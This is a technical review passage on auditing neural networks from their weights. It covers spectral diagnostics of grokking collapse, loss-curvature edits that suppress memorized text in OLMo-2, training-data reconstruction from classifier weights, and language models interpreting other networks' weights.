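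During the collapse, α also fell in the digit network but rose in the addition network. In the addition network, α was nearly the same after the collapse as before grokking, so it could not distinguish the two states. Prakash and Martin reply that this network's whole spectrum followed a power law, not just the tail, and that traps distorted the fit. That may explain the discrepancy, but it also means that α can be unreliable in the damaged networks it is meant to identify. They recommend looking at plots of the spectrum as well as α. *Grokking and Generalization Collapse* (2025), which covered only the digit network, presented α as sufficient to separate all three phases, but the 2026 paper treats it as secondary to traps.

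### What the traps consist of

Trap counts rose in both tasks. A follow-up, *Detecting overfitting in Neural Networks during long-horizon grokking using Random Matrix Theory* (Prakash and Martin, 2026), added a small language model trained on invented facts, and traps again appeared as its test performance began to decline. Traps did not perfectly separate the grokking phase from the collapse, since five checkpoints of the digit network from the grokking phase averaged 2.3 traps across all layers, compared with 34 after the collapse.

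The February paper had used a standard test of fit that assumes independent observations, but eigenvalues of the same matrix are not independent. In the follow-up, Prakash and Martin instead compared the digit network's first layer with 1,000 random matrices of the same size, and the collapsed layer deviated from the Marchenko-Pastur law more than any of them. They also give the size of the main trap in the second layer just before the collapse as about 6.3 instead of 10^6.5 (roughly three million). The Marchenko-Pastur edge for a square matrix with unit variance is 4, so this trap was clear but not enormous.

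Prakash and Martin then altered the collapsed digit network to find out what caused its traps. The unaltered network had an average of 38.2 traps over repeated shuffles. Subtracting each layer's mean left 36.4, so a shared offset was not the main cause. Setting the largest weights to zero, one for each trap, left 22.8. They conclude that traps are more complex than a few large weights. But zeroing those weights removed 40% of the traps by changing about 40 of nearly 200,000 weights. The remaining traps must also come from the values of the weights, since the shuffle preserves nothing else.

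Kurtosis, a simpler statistic for outliers that measures how much extreme values dominate a distribution, tracked overfitting in the language model but not in the addition network. The shuffle test worked in both and, unlike kurtosis, has a threshold from random matrix theory.

Some evidence suggests that the traps cause part of the decline. Prakash and Martin continued training the collapsed digit network, which had a test accuracy of 50.33%. Ordinary training raised this only to 50.75%, while removing traps during training raised it to 64.46%. Editing the largest weights by a comparable amount raised accuracy to 58.92%, a gain more than half as large as that from removing traps.

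However, some traps had no effect on the outputs, and removing others made the network worse. Prakash and Martin also show mathematically that traps are not always harmful in linear regression. If the model has ten times as many features as training examples, one dominant input direction that is relevant to the target raises the test error when its extra variance is less than 80 times the background level, and lowers it when the extra variance is greater.

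To rank traps by importance, they remove each one and measure how much the outputs change on random inputs. These scores had rank correlations of 0.71 to 0.90 with the changes in test error. A high score shows that a trap matters, but only labelled data can show whether removing it helps. For the digit network, the random inputs had the same mean and variance as MNIST images, so the ranking used some information about the data.

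The traps may also contain traces of what the digit network learned. The strongest direction in its first layer looked like noise before grokking, a smooth ring when accuracy was highest, and a shape like an 8 after the collapse. Prakash and Martin interpret this as memorization of prototypes from the training set. But a general template for a digit is different from a stored copy of one training image, and they did not measure whether training on any given image changed the network's behaviour on that image.

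### Other diagnostics and the gpt-oss models

The February paper compared α and traps with four other measures. The weight norm kept growing in the digit network's main run, both while test accuracy improved and while it fell. In the run with smaller initial weights, the norm averaged 17.5 before grokking, 16.8 during it and 27.6 afterwards. A developer watching that run could have noticed the rise, but an auditor with only the final weights would not know what value to expect.

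The other three measures also missed the collapse or gave ambiguous signals:

- Activation sparsity, the share of inactive units, rose before grokking and continued to rise through the collapse.
- Absolute weight entropy, which summarizes the spread of weight sizes, fell sharply during the collapse, although earlier work had treated a sharp fall as a sign of generalization.
- Local circuit complexity, which measures how much the outputs change after setting 10% of the weights to zero, stayed low.

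Prakash and Martin also applied WeightWatcher to gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, two open-weight language models from OpenAI. In February they reported an unusual number of layers with α below 2 and many traps, and suggested that these anomalies might harm performance unpredictably. The follow-up treats the traps only as grounds for further testing. It does not test whether the flagged layers memorize more text or generalize worse than others. Martin's November paper presents the α results again and calls the warning thresholds heuristic.

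### Whether α predicts model quality

Training settings also affect α, which makes it harder to compare between models. In *Traditional and Heavy-Tailed Self Regularization in Neural Network Models* (2019), Martin and Mahoney reduced the batch size, the number of examples used for each weight update, from 500 to 2. This alone changed the spectra of a small image classifier from nearly random to heavy-tailed. Accuracy also improved, so they interpret the heavy tail as a sign of the regularizing effect of small batches. But an auditor who doesn't know the batch size cannot tell how much of a difference in α comes from it.

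Depth can create a misleading correlation too. Models in an architecture family such as ResNet differ mainly in depth, and the deeper ones are usually more accurate, so any measure that changes with depth will appear to predict accuracy within the family. The grokking experiments avoid this problem by following the same network during training, but they cannot show that a threshold applies to other architectures.

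α does poorly in the most direct test across architectures. *Why Heavy-Tailed Weight Spectra Predict Model Quality* (Wilson, Hodgkinson and colleagues, 2026) compared spectral measures with the ImageNet accuracy of published image classifiers. The theory predicts that, above 2, a lower α means a better model, so the rank correlation between α and accuracy should be negative. It was −0.70 for ResNet models, 0.00 for DenseNet, +0.95 for VGG and +0.54 across all three families. Each family contains only a few models, so the individual figures are imprecise, but a measure whose correlation with accuracy changes sign between architectures can't be used to judge an unfamiliar model.

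Those results used older versions of the weights, on which norm-based spectral measures did well. The squared Frobenius norm had a correlation of −0.88 across the three families. On a wider set of models with current weights, excluding vision transformers and models with dropout near the output, its correlation was +0.54 and α's was +0.58. Wilson and colleagues suggest that developers have optimized the newer weights so thoroughly that the older measures no longer work. The study is not fully independent of the theory, since Mahoney is a co-author and the acknowledgements thank Martin, but if anything this makes the negative result for α more credible.

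Wilson and colleagues propose a different measure, the Bayes free energy of the final layer. Apart from a constant, it is half the logarithm of the arithmetic mean of the eigenvalues of *W*ᵀ*W* divided by their geometric mean. For eigenvalues of 9, 1, 1 and 1, the means are 3 and 1.73, and the result is 0.27. Equal eigenvalues give zero, and lower values should indicate better models. The measure's correlation with accuracy was −0.71 for the current image classifiers and −0.77 for six Qwen3.5 language models. However, it failed on vision transformers and on models with dropout just before the final layer.

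They also tracked the free energy, calculated from one inner layer, while training a classifier on random labels. Its correlation with the test loss was 0.82. But for image classifiers during training, the calculation includes a constant that they set using the epoch with the lowest test error, so it requires test data, which a weights-only method is supposed to do without.

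## Finding memorized text through loss curvature

An auditor can calculate α and find correlation traps from the weights alone, but neither shows which parts of a matrix store training passages and which carry general skills. Merullo and colleagues try to tell these parts apart by measuring loss curvature, which is how fast the slope of the loss changes as the weights move in a given direction. So far, their method works better for suppressing memorized text than for detecting it.

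### The Hessian and K-FAC

At the end of training, the loss is close to a minimum, so moving the weights a small distance *t* in a given direction raises the loss by about ½ × *c* × *t*², where *c* is the curvature in that direction. If *t* is 0.1, the loss rises by 0.5 when *c* is 100, but by 0.0005 when *c* is 0.1. Researchers call high-curvature directions sharp and low-curvature directions flat.

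The Hessian is the table of the loss's second derivatives for every pair of weights. Its eigenvectors are directions in the space of weights, and each eigenvector's eigenvalue is the loss's curvature in that direction. A language model's full Hessian is far too large to compute. Even a single weight matrix with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its Hessian has a trillion entries.

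K-FAC (Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) replaces this table with two much smaller ones:

1. It runs data through the model and records the inputs *a* to the weight matrix, along with the gradients *g*, which measure how the loss responds to small changes in the matrix's outputs.
2. It averages the products *aa*ᵀ to get *A*, the covariance of the inputs, and the products *gg*ᵀ to get *G*, the covariance of the output gradients.
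3. It approximates the curvature as *G* ⊗ *A*, where ⊗ means multiplying every entry of *G* by every entry of *A*.

Strictly speaking, K-FAC estimates the Fisher information matrix, which is the average Hessian when the labels come from the model's own predictions, so it needs no labelled data. For the matrix above, it stores two million numbers instead of a trillion. *CrispEdit* (2026) relies on the same reduction in storage to edit language models along flat directions. However, K-FAC ignores interactions between layers and assumes that the inputs and gradients within a layer are independent, as *AI Engram* (2026) explains.

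Each eigenvector *v* of *A* is a pattern of inputs, and each eigenvector *u* of *G* is a pattern of outputs. Their product *uv*ᵀ is a rank-one matrix, which responds to that input pattern only and produces that output pattern only. Any weight matrix *W* is a weighted sum of such parts:

*W* = Σ *C*ᵢⱼ *u*ᵢ *v*ⱼᵀ, where *C*ᵢⱼ = *u*ᵢᵀ *W* *v*ⱼ

The estimated curvature of each part is the eigenvalue of *u* times the eigenvalue of *v*. Suppose *G* has eigenvalues 3 and 1, and *A* has eigenvalues 4 and 1. The four parts then have curvatures of 12, 4, 3 and 1, which add up to 20. To edit a matrix, Merullo and colleagues keep the parts with the highest curvature, in descending order, until they make up at least a chosen share of the total. They set the coefficients of the rest to zero. If that share were 75%, they would keep the parts with curvatures of 12 and 4 and remove the other two.

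### Sharp for one example, flat on average

Earlier studies found that the loss on a single memorized example is unusually sharp, because a small change to the weights breaks exact recall. But each memorized example depends on a different direction in weight space, so these directions look flat when K-FAC averages the curvature over many examples.

Suppose the data consist of 1,000 passages, one of which is a poem that the model has memorized. One direction in the weights supports grammar and another stores the poem:

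| Direction | Curvature on the poem | Curvature on each other passage | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Poem | 100 | 0 | 0.1 |

On the poem alone, the loss curves 100 times as sharply along the poem's direction as along the grammar direction. Averaged over all 1,000 passages, the poem's direction has a curvature of about 0.1, compared with 1 for grammar. A memorized software licence would have its own direction, also with an average curvature of about 0.1. But if the poem made up 50 of the 1,000 passages, its direction would average 5 and look more important than grammar. The method therefore depends on each memorized text being rare in the sample.

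Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues (2026), in *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks*, tested this explanation by measuring what share of the examples contributes to each direction's curvature. In the invented case, the share is 100% for the grammar direction and 0.1% for the poem's. They trained a small image classifier on CIFAR10 plus 500 images of random noise with random labels. In the first layer, the real images dominated the sharp directions and the noise images dominated the flat ones, as expected. But when they instead gave wrong labels to 10% of the real images, the mislabelled images contributed in the same proportion at every level of curvature. The explanation seems to fit some kinds of memorization better than others.

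### Removing the flat directions

Merullo and colleagues applied K-FAC to OLMo-2 7B's MLP blocks, which process each token separately. They first compared how strongly the input directions responded to memorized passages and to other text. At layer 22, the flattest half of these directions responded 23.1% more strongly to memorized text on average, while the sharpest tenth responded 26% more strongly to other text.

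They then edited layers 23 to 25, keeping 60% of the total curvature in two of the three matrices in each block. One test used passages from the training data, with 64 tokens as the prompt and the next 48 as the continuation. The other used 512 historical quotations whose last eight tokens the model could complete. They compared this edit with BalancedSubnet, a supervised method that uses examples of memorized and ordinary text to learn which weights to remove. They also tried removing parts of the matrices by singular value instead of curvature.

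| Model | Training passages recited exactly | Quotations recited exactly | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 99.9% | 99.9% | 19.04 |
| BalancedSubnet | 6.0% | 60.0% | 23.59 |
| K-FAC | 3.4% | 16.1% | 22.84 |
| Singular values | 3.0% | 17.5% | 22.49 |

Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text. The increase from 19.04 to 22.84 means the geometric mean probability of the correct token fell from about 5.3% to 4.4%.

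The quotations are the more informative test, because none of the methods used them for training or tuning. BalancedSubnet mostly suppressed passages like those it had been trained on, while the K-FAC edit removed something many memorized texts share. The K-FAC edit was less effective on the 1B version of the model, which still reproduced 27.7% of the quotations after the edit.

These figures show that the edit suppresses memorized text, but not that it erases it. The edited 7B model still reproduced 23.8% of the quotations with at least three-quarters of the continuation intact. When Merullo and colleagues shifted the position of the prompts, the average length of exactly matching text rose from 6.6 to 13.3 tokens. They do not claim to have removed the memories completely, and they expect further training to bring some back.

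The results were clearer in a vision transformer trained with random labels on 10% of its images. Before the edit, the model gave the memorized wrong label for 81.6% of those images and the true label for 10.5%. After the edit, it gave the memorized label for 3.5% and the true label for 66.5%. Its accuracy on new images also rose by 4.7 percentage points.

### Damage to arithmetic and rare facts

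In the language model, the flat parts also contained useful abilities. Merullo and colleagues measured how much of its original performance the 7B model kept on different tasks:

| Task | Share of original performance kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Questions with the source text supplied | 93–99% |
| Factual questions without a source | 74–86% |
| Arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorized text | 3–16% |

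In one problem, the model had to add 20, 80 and 160 sheep. The edited model repeated the original model's reasoning word for word, then gave the total as 220 instead of 260. On factual questions, accuracy fell most for the rarest relations. Accuracy in naming companies' chief executives fell by 78% relative to the original model's, while accuracy in naming countries' largest cities barely changed.

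The model may have memorized some sums, or arithmetic may depend on precise mechanisms that few inputs use. Merullo and colleagues cannot tell which, because both would produce flat directions. Flatness measures only how rarely the data depend on a direction.

A simple linear model by Bernstein and colleagues shows how weak but useful information gets mixed with memorized noise. Its inputs contain *r* informative features and *d* meaningless ones, each with a variance of 1, and it has *n* training examples. An informative feature stands out from the noise only if its variance exceeds:

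1 + √(*d* / (*n* − *r*))

With 100 meaningless features and *n* − *r* = 400, the threshold is 1.5. A useful feature with a variance of 1.2 would fall below it, so removing the low-curvature directions would discard part of that feature along with the noise. The removal is worthwhile when many labels are wrong, but when few are wrong, the model does best if nothing is removed.

### Curvature as a detector

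A 23% difference in average response is not enough to judge a detector, because the responses to individual passages might overlap almost completely or hardly at all. Merullo and colleagues did not report an AUC or a true positive rate for identifying memorized passages. Every K-FAC spectrum has a flattest half, even in a model that has memorized nothing, so flat directions alone are not evidence of memorization. To interpret these directions, an auditor needs some text that the model is known to have memorized and some that it is known not to have memorized.

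The method also needs more information than its lack of labels suggests. Merullo and colleagues estimated curvature using text from OLMo-2's training mixture, which is public, but many developers keep theirs secret. The researchers also used known memorized passages to choose which layers to edit. *Understanding Memorization via Loss Curvature*, an explainer from Goodfire, the company where they did the work, calls the method "not yet mature" and suggests that statistics of the data might eventually replace those passages.

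The results depend heavily on the choice of layer. When Bernstein and colleagues kept only the 45 sharpest directions in their classifier's first layer, it remained almost as accurate on real images but gave less than 30% of the noise images the labels it had been trained to give. In the last layer, accuracy on both kinds of image rose together as they kept more directions, so selecting directions by curvature did not separate the two. They calculated the curvature exactly, so errors in K-FAC do not explain this.

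The result of the experiment with wrong labels also depended on the data used to measure curvature. When Bernstein and colleagues used only correctly labelled images, the sharp directions across the whole network favoured the true labels. This separation broke down when they included the mislabelled images, although it remained in some individual layers. An auditor who could remove the mislabelled images beforehand would already know much of what the test is meant to find.

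Merullo and colleagues also found that stronger weight decay usually sharpened the separation between memorized and other images in their vision transformers. A weak separation could therefore mean that a model has memorized little, or that its developer used little weight decay.

Measuring curvature for one example at a time does not necessarily solve these problems. In *Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models*, Sule, Yu and colleagues (2026) measured how the loss of image generators curves as the image changes, rather than as the weights change. In models trained on small pictures of faces, the average curvature on training images began to differ from the average on new images just as the models began to copy their training data. But the curvature of an individual image did not predict how often a model copied it. A developer could use the averages to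 decide when to stop training, but not to identify which faces the model had stored.

An auditor could still use curvature to examine a suspected passage, by removing the low-curvature parts of the weights and checking whether the model stops reciting it. But if the model recited a long, distinctive passage, that output was already good evidence of memorization.

### A version based on singular values

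The singular-value edit has the advantage that its decomposition needs no data. It performed nearly the same as K-FAC on the 7B model, but on the 1B model it left 39.6% of the quotations intact, compared with 27.7% for K-FAC. In the vision transformer, both edits reduced memorized labels to 3.5%, but the singular-value edit recovered fewer true labels (58.9%, compared with 66.5% for K-FAC) and barely improved accuracy on new images.

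Merullo and colleagues suggest that the edit may work because a matrix's largest singular values often correspond to the most frequent input patterns. If so, the directions with small singular values would be roughly the same as the flat directions. They did not test this explanation directly.

But a small singular value is not a reliable sign of memorization. In OLMo-2's last layer, the largest tenth of the singular directions responded 26% more strongly to memorized text, the opposite of what this explanation predicts. The edit also needed tuning, and the share removed at the best settings varied widely between matrices. An auditor with only the weights could calculate the decomposition but would not know which parts of it stored text.

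### The dispute over localization

Detection would be easier if memorized text were confined to a few identifiable weights. *Neuron-Level Differentiation of Memorization and Generalization in Large Language Models* (2024) concludes from experiments with planted input-output pairs that memorization and generalization use separable neurons. Other studies implicate different layers. *Guess or Recall?* (2025) describes one that linked memorization to a single attention head (a component that moves information between tokens) in the lower layers, and another that reduced recitation by switching off attention in the highest layers. For image generators, *Memorization Lives in a Few Attention Heads* (2026) selected a few heads that contained 61% of the neurons an earlier method had associated with memorization.

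Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, provide some of the best evidence that memorization is localized. They estimated how much each weight in the open model Pythia-1B had contributed to learning 64 passages the model had memorized. Setting roughly 20,000 weights (about 0.002% of the total) to zero stopped the model from reproducing any of the passages, with little effect on its loss on other text. In models with up to a billion parameters, altering a single attention head was enough.

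However, stopping recitation does not prove that the edited weights stored the text, because the edit could instead have prevented the model from recognizing the prompt. Eichin and colleagues found that the influences behind memorization were spread across the model and peaked in the lower layers. They also needed the memorized passages in order to rank the weights, so the ranking cannot reveal memorization of a passage that nobody suspects.

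The results also suggest that the model stores rare and repeated passages differently. Updates from other data had almost no effect on the memory of passages that occurred up to five times in the training data. They tended to overwrite the memory of more frequent passages, so the model had to keep relearning them. The idea that each memory has its own direction, which other examples hardly use, therefore fits the rare passages better.

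The main argument against localization is that memorized text relies on the model's general knowledge of language. In *Memorization Sinks*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025) trained small models on children's stories and repeated 100 of them 128 times. In a second version, they attached random strings of tokens to the repeated stories. They tried to find and remove the neurons responsible for the memorization. One method removed the random strings with little damage but was less successful with the ordinary stories. They also prove, for a simplified linear network, that training does not converge to a solution that keeps memorization separate from general features.

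This is a reason for caution about the vision experiments, since random labels resemble the random strings more than they resemble natural prose. The quotations in the OLMo-2 test were natural prose. The K-FAC edit suppressed most of them but also made the model worse at predicting ordinary text, as entanglement would. Memories can also be entangled with each other. *Mitigating Memorization in LLMs using Activation Steering* (2025) reports that removing the neurons located for one memorized sequence often affects others.

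Ghosal and colleagues propose creating the separation during training by reserving a set of neurons for each repeated passage. In models with up to 1.7 billion parameters, removing these neurons closed more than half of the gap in loss between repeated and unseen passages, and the models were no worse at predicting new text than ordinarily trained models. Developers could use this method, but it does not help an auditor inspect a model trained in the usual way.

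Goodfire takes a middle position. It argues that many memorized texts share a region of the curvature spectrum, but leaves open whether memorization belongs to a particular layer or attention head. The OLMo-2 results support this for memorized text in aggregate, but they don't show where any one passage is stored.

### The local learning coefficient

K-FAC treats the loss near the trained weights as a quadratic bowl. This works poorly where many combinations of weights give the same function. The local learning coefficient, written λ, allows for such cases. Let *V*(ε) be the volume of nearby weight settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum. For small ε, and ignoring logarithmic factors:

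*V*(ε) ∝ ε^λ

If a network has a single weight *w* and its loss is *w*², the range of *w* that keeps the loss below ε has a width proportional to ε^(1/2), so λ is 1/2. If the loss is *w*⁴, λ is 1/4, and if the weight has no effect on the loss, λ is 0. The Hessian at *w* = 0 cannot distinguish the last two cases because the second derivative is zero in both. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026) explains that a model with *d* weights has a λ of *d*/2 if the data determine every weight, and that each direction in weight space the data leave unconstrained lowers λ.

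*A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) points out that rescaling the weights does not change λ. This is an advantage over curvature, which does change. For example, multiplying one layer by 10 and dividing the next by 10 lowers the curvature in the first layer by a factor of 100 and raises it in the second by the same factor.

Estimating λ also requires data. The usual method takes a random walk near the trained weights and records the loss, and *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) notes that this method needs many passes through the data to settle. Researchers can now estimate λ for models with billions of parameters, but *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* acknowledges that λ alone cannot show which computation a change in λ reflects.

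λ doesn't reflect the difference in curvature that K-FAC uses to detect memorization. In the poem example, the grammar direction has an average curvature of 1 and the poem direction has 0.1, but both are quadratic, so each adds exactly 1/2 to λ. Practical estimates use a finite tolerance and may retain some of the difference, but a high λ could still come from either stored text or many useful skills.

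## Recovering training data from the parameters

Loss curvature can help suppress a memorized text, but it doesn't reveal what the text was. Some researchers have tried to work backwards from the weights to the training data. They have recovered recognizable images from small classifiers. For language models, they have found public text that can stand in for secret training data and asked other language models to infer the data from the weights.

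### Classifier weights as a sum of gradients

The method for classifiers relies on what happens when training continues long after a network has fitted its data. Suppose a network has a single output, which should be positive for examples labelled +1 and negative for those labelled −1. The margin on an example is the output times the label. Every training step adds a contribution from each example to the parameters, in the direction that raises that example's margin fastest. With the usual logistic loss, examples with small margins contribute far more. An example with a margin of 5 counts about 150 times as much as one with a margin of 10.

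As training continues, the weights grow and the margins spread apart, so the examples with the smallest margins come to dominate each step. The starting weights become negligible by comparison. In the limit, and apart from an overall scale, the weights satisfy:

*θ* = *q*₁*y*₁*g*₁ + … + *q*ₙ*y*ₙ*g*ₙ

Here *θ* is the list of the network's weights and *y*ᵢ is the label of training example *i*. The gradient *g*ᵢ measures how the network's output on that example responds to a small change in each weight. The coefficient *q*ᵢ is never negative and can be positive only for examples with the smallest margin.

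This equation is one of the KKT (Karush–Kuhn–Tucker) conditions for margin maximization, the problem of finding the smallest weights that give every training example a margin of at least 1. The proof assumes that training steps are infinitely small and that multiplying all the weights by a number multiplies the output by a fixed power of that number, as in simple ReLU networks with no biases after the first layer.

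Haim, Yehudai and colleagues (2022), in *Reconstructing Training Data from Trained Neural Networks*, search for images that satisfy the condition:

1. They create at least twice as many random candidate images as there are training images, and label half of them +1 and half −1.
2. They give each candidate a random coefficient and calculate the sum of gradients in the formula.
3. They adjust the images and coefficients to bring the sum closer to the actual weights, with penalties for negative coefficients and for pixel values outside the valid range.

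This requires only the weights, the pixel range and an upper limit on the number of training images. Haim and colleagues tested it on two networks, each with two hidden layers of 1,000 units and trained on 500 images. One network distinguished odd from even MNIST digits, and the other animals from vehicles in CIFAR10. For the CIFAR10 network, the search adjusts about 3.1 million numbers to match about 4.1 million weights, so the weights could in principle contain enough information to determine the images.

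The search recovered dozens of training images, slightly noisy but clearly recognizable. Model inversion, an older technique that looks for inputs that produce extreme outputs, produced only blurry images typical of a class. At most three or four of the first layer's 1,000 units had weights that resembled a training image, so the training images were not simply visible in that layer.

The networks were unusually well suited to data recovery. Haim and colleagues trained them for a million steps, using all the images at every step, and started the first layer from very small weights, which improved the results. Recovery was harder with larger training sets and with convolutional networks, the standard type for images.

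The researchers could also identify the recovered images more easily than an auditor could. They ran the search 100 times, producing 100,000 candidates per network, and selected the best ones by comparing them with the real training images. An auditor without those images would have to recognize the genuine ones among many failures.

### Several classes, weight decay and fine-tuning

Buzaglo, Haim and colleagues (2023), in *Deconstructing Data Reconstruction*, extended the method to classifiers with more than two classes. They trained a two-class network and a ten-class network on 500 CIFAR10 images each. They counted a training image as recovered if its structural similarity to some candidate reconstruction was above 0.4, a level at which the two looked alike. They recovered 40 images from the two-class network and 101 from the ten-class network. They attribute this to networks with more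 classes having more training examples close to a boundary between classes, which are the examples the method can recover.

Buzaglo and colleagues also derived a version for networks trained with weight decay. When such a network reaches a minimum, the penalty's pull towards zero exactly balances the gradients from the training examples, so the weights are again a weighted sum of those gradients. This argument doesn't depend on margins and also covers networks that predict quantities instead of classes. At some strengths, weight decay increased the number and quality of the recovered images and made recovery from a convolutional network possible. A developer who uses weight decay to reduce overfitting could therefore make training images easier to recover. The largest training set from which they recovered images had 5,000 examples, which is tiny by current standards.

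In transfer learning, a developer trains an existing model further on new data. *No Prior, No Leakage* (Refael, Smorodinsky and colleagues, 2025) describes a related method by Loo and colleagues for reconstructing the new data. The method requires the weights from before the additional training, which an auditor can obtain if the base model is public. However, its theoretical guarantee assumes an infinitely wide network and inputs of equal length.

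### Different data can give the same weights

Haim and colleagues acknowledged that they could not fully explain why the search finds real training images, since nothing guarantees that only one dataset fits the weights. A small example shows the problem. Take a linear classifier with two inputs and no constant term, and train it on the point (1, *c*) labelled +1 and the point (−1, *c*) labelled −1. Margin maximization gives the weights (1, 0) for every positive *c*, and the KKT condition holds with both coefficients equal to ½:

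½ × (1, *c*) − ½ × (−1, *c*) = (1, 0)

The value of *c* cancels out. If the first input were a test result and the second a patient's age, the classifier would be the same whether both patients were 30 or both were 80. Knowing the range of human ages would rule out some values of *c* but would not determine *c*.

The weights don't determine the number of training points either. Replacing (1, *c*) with the two points (1, *c* + 1) and (1, *c* − 1), each with a coefficient of ¼, leaves the sum unchanged.

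Refael and colleagues prove that similar replacements work in two-layer ReLU networks. While the same units stay active, the gradient changes linearly with the input, so splitting one training point into two or merging two into one can leave the sum unchanged. If the training data don't span the whole input space, the alternative points can be arbitrarily far from every real one. Suppose a corner pixel is zero in every training image. After training to the limit, the first-layer weights for that pixel are also zero. Replacing each image with two copies, one with a value of 1,000 in that corner and the other with −1,000, would then fit the weights equally well.

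Limits on pixel values rule out such absurd images, so a successful reconstruction depends partly on those limits. To test how much, Refael and colleagues trained a network on 500 artificial points at a distance of 1 from the origin, then started the search at various distances from it. The final values of the search objective were almost identical, between 330 and 332, but the candidates were further from the real data when the search started at the wrong distance. They also added a constant to every pixel of a CIFAR10 training set and removed the penalty on pixel values. The search recovered only vague features of a few images when the constant was 0.5, and failed completely when it was 5.

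These results show that a candidate can fit the weights well without being real training data. They are less reassuring about privacy than the title *No Prior, No Leakage* suggests, because an attacker usually knows the valid range of pixel values. Refael and colleagues suggest shifting the data by a secret amount as a defence, but accept that an attacker might infer the shift from the model.

Haim and colleagues found that longer training improved reconstruction. Refael and colleagues argue that it makes reconstruction less reliable, because they prove that other datasets that fit the weights can lie further from the training data as the network approaches the limit. Both groups could be right, since the proofs assume that the attacker has no prior knowledge, while the earlier experiments used known limits on pixel values.

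### When the weights do determine the data

Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Data Reconstruction*, identify some networks whose weights uniquely determine their training data. They consider two-layer networks in which each hidden unit raises its input to a fixed power. If the power is 1, the network is linear, and the KKT condition determines only a weighted sum of the training points, as in the example above.

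If the power is 2, the condition determines only a matrix built from products of the input values. Different sets of points can give the same matrix. For example, with equal coefficients and the same label, the points (1, 0) and (0, 1) give the same matrix as (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6).

With a power of 3 or more, the weights can determine a larger array of products, which usually breaks down into individual training points in only one way. Shen and colleagues prove that it is then possible to recover all the examples with the smallest margin, under these assumptions:

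- The weights satisfy the KKT conditions exactly.
- The hidden layer is wide enough, and its units varied enough, to determine the array.
- The training inputs are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others.
- Every training input has length 1. Otherwise, with a power of 3, doubling an input and dividing its coefficient by 8 would make no difference.

The required width, which Shen and colleagues call moderate, grows quickly with the number of inputs. For a power of 3 and *d* inputs, the network needs at least *d*(*d* + 1)/2 hidden units, which is 55 for 10 inputs and 307,720 for a 784-pixel MNIST image. The networks that Haim and colleagues attacked had 1,000 units per layer and used ReLU, so the theorem does not explain why those attacks worked. The theorem is compatible with the results of Refael and colleagues, because splitting a point relies on the gradient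 changing linearly with the input, and with a power of 3 it does not.

Even a unique solution may be hard to find. When Shen and colleagues ran Haim's search on a network trained on 500 images, the objective kept improving, but the candidates first approached the real images and then moved away from them. An auditor would have no obvious way to know when to stop. To address this, Shen and colleagues split a candidate into two slightly different ones when the search stalls, which improved the results of several reconstruction methods.

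### Finding substitutes for fine-tuning data

The search adjusts pixel values gradually, which is impossible with text because there is no intermediate value between two words. Morris, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights*, therefore select existing documents from a public collection. They compare a fine-tuned model with its base model, a difference that some detectors of hidden behaviour also use. Their method, SELECT, has three main steps:

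1. The fine-tuned model labels each public document.
2. For each document, they calculate how training on it would change the last layer of the model, both at the base weights and at points between the base and fine-tuned weights.
3. They choose documents one at a time so that the combined change points as closely as possible from the base model to the fine-tuned one.

Choosing the documents with the best individual matches worked badly because they were too similar to each other.

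To test the method, they fine-tuned GPT-2 Medium, a small language model, on 10,000 examples from each of several classification datasets. They then selected 1,000 of 10,000 Wikipedia passages, none of which came from the real training data, and trained a new model on those 1,000.

| Task | Random passages | Passages chosen by SELECT | Real data |
|---|---|---|---|
| News topics (AG News) | 65.6% | 80.1% | 88.3% |
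| Types of encyclopedia entry (DBPedia) | 40.2% | 59.9% | 88.0% |
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 55.2% | 63.8% | 80.9% |

On AG News, the selection closed about 64% of the gap in accuracy between random passages and the real data, compared with about 41% and 33% on the other tasks. Accuracy also depended on the public collection, and was only 36.3% on AG News when the researchers selected from film reviews instead of Wikipedia.

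These figures measure how useful the selected passages are for training, not how well the method recovers the actual records. On AG News, the measured distance in meaning between the selected and real texts was 1.07 for SELECT, only slightly lower than the 1.11 for random passages. In a separate test, replacing all the selected texts with real ones reduced the distance to 0.685. The passages taught the new model to recognize news topics without being close copies of the original articles.

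For Llama 3.2 models fine-tuned on general web text, SELECT also found useful training data. With the 3B model, training on the selected texts gave a perplexity of 2.30, compared with 3.31 for randomly selected texts and 2.01 for the real data. But the selected texts were no more similar to the real ones than random texts were. On the 1B model, choosing the documents with the lowest perplexity did almost as well as SELECT (2.63 against 2.61).

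Morris and colleagues also mixed the real training data into the public collection. Accuracy and similarity improved as the real data's share rose from about 10% to 90%. They interpret this as a sign that an attacker might be able to locate leaked records, but random selection would also pick more real records as their share rose. A stronger test would measure how often SELECT picks a real record over a similar one that the model never saw.

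The selected documents could suggest to an auditor what kind of text a developer used for fine-tuning, but they can't show that a particular patient's file was part of it. SELECT can't find a record that is missing from the public collection. SELECT also requires the base model and works best with some knowledge of the training procedure, such as the optimizer.

### Asking a language model to read the weights

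A general-purpose language model can also examine another network's weights as rows of numbers. In 2026, Takehi and colleagues at MIT gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the weights of small networks and asked it what the networks had learned to do. Kundu (2026) describes the results in *Same Fix, Different Weights* and repeats the study with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

Astra named the video game that each of four networks had learned to play. It also identified the language that each of three small text models had learned from (Python, English or romanized Japanese) in both attempts per model. A fixed default answer can't explain this result, because the three correct answers were different. But Takehi and colleagues made only one to four attempts at most tasks, gave no grading rules and reported no controls for guesses based on general expectations.

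As safeguards, Kundu wrote the grading rules before each experiment, made three to five attempts per network in most tests, and included ten networks with random, untrained weights. Claude correctly identified all ten as untrained, often because it recognized the standard range of starting values, so it didn't invent a task for every set of numbers. But all ten were small game-playing or image networks, so they don't test Claude's answers about text.

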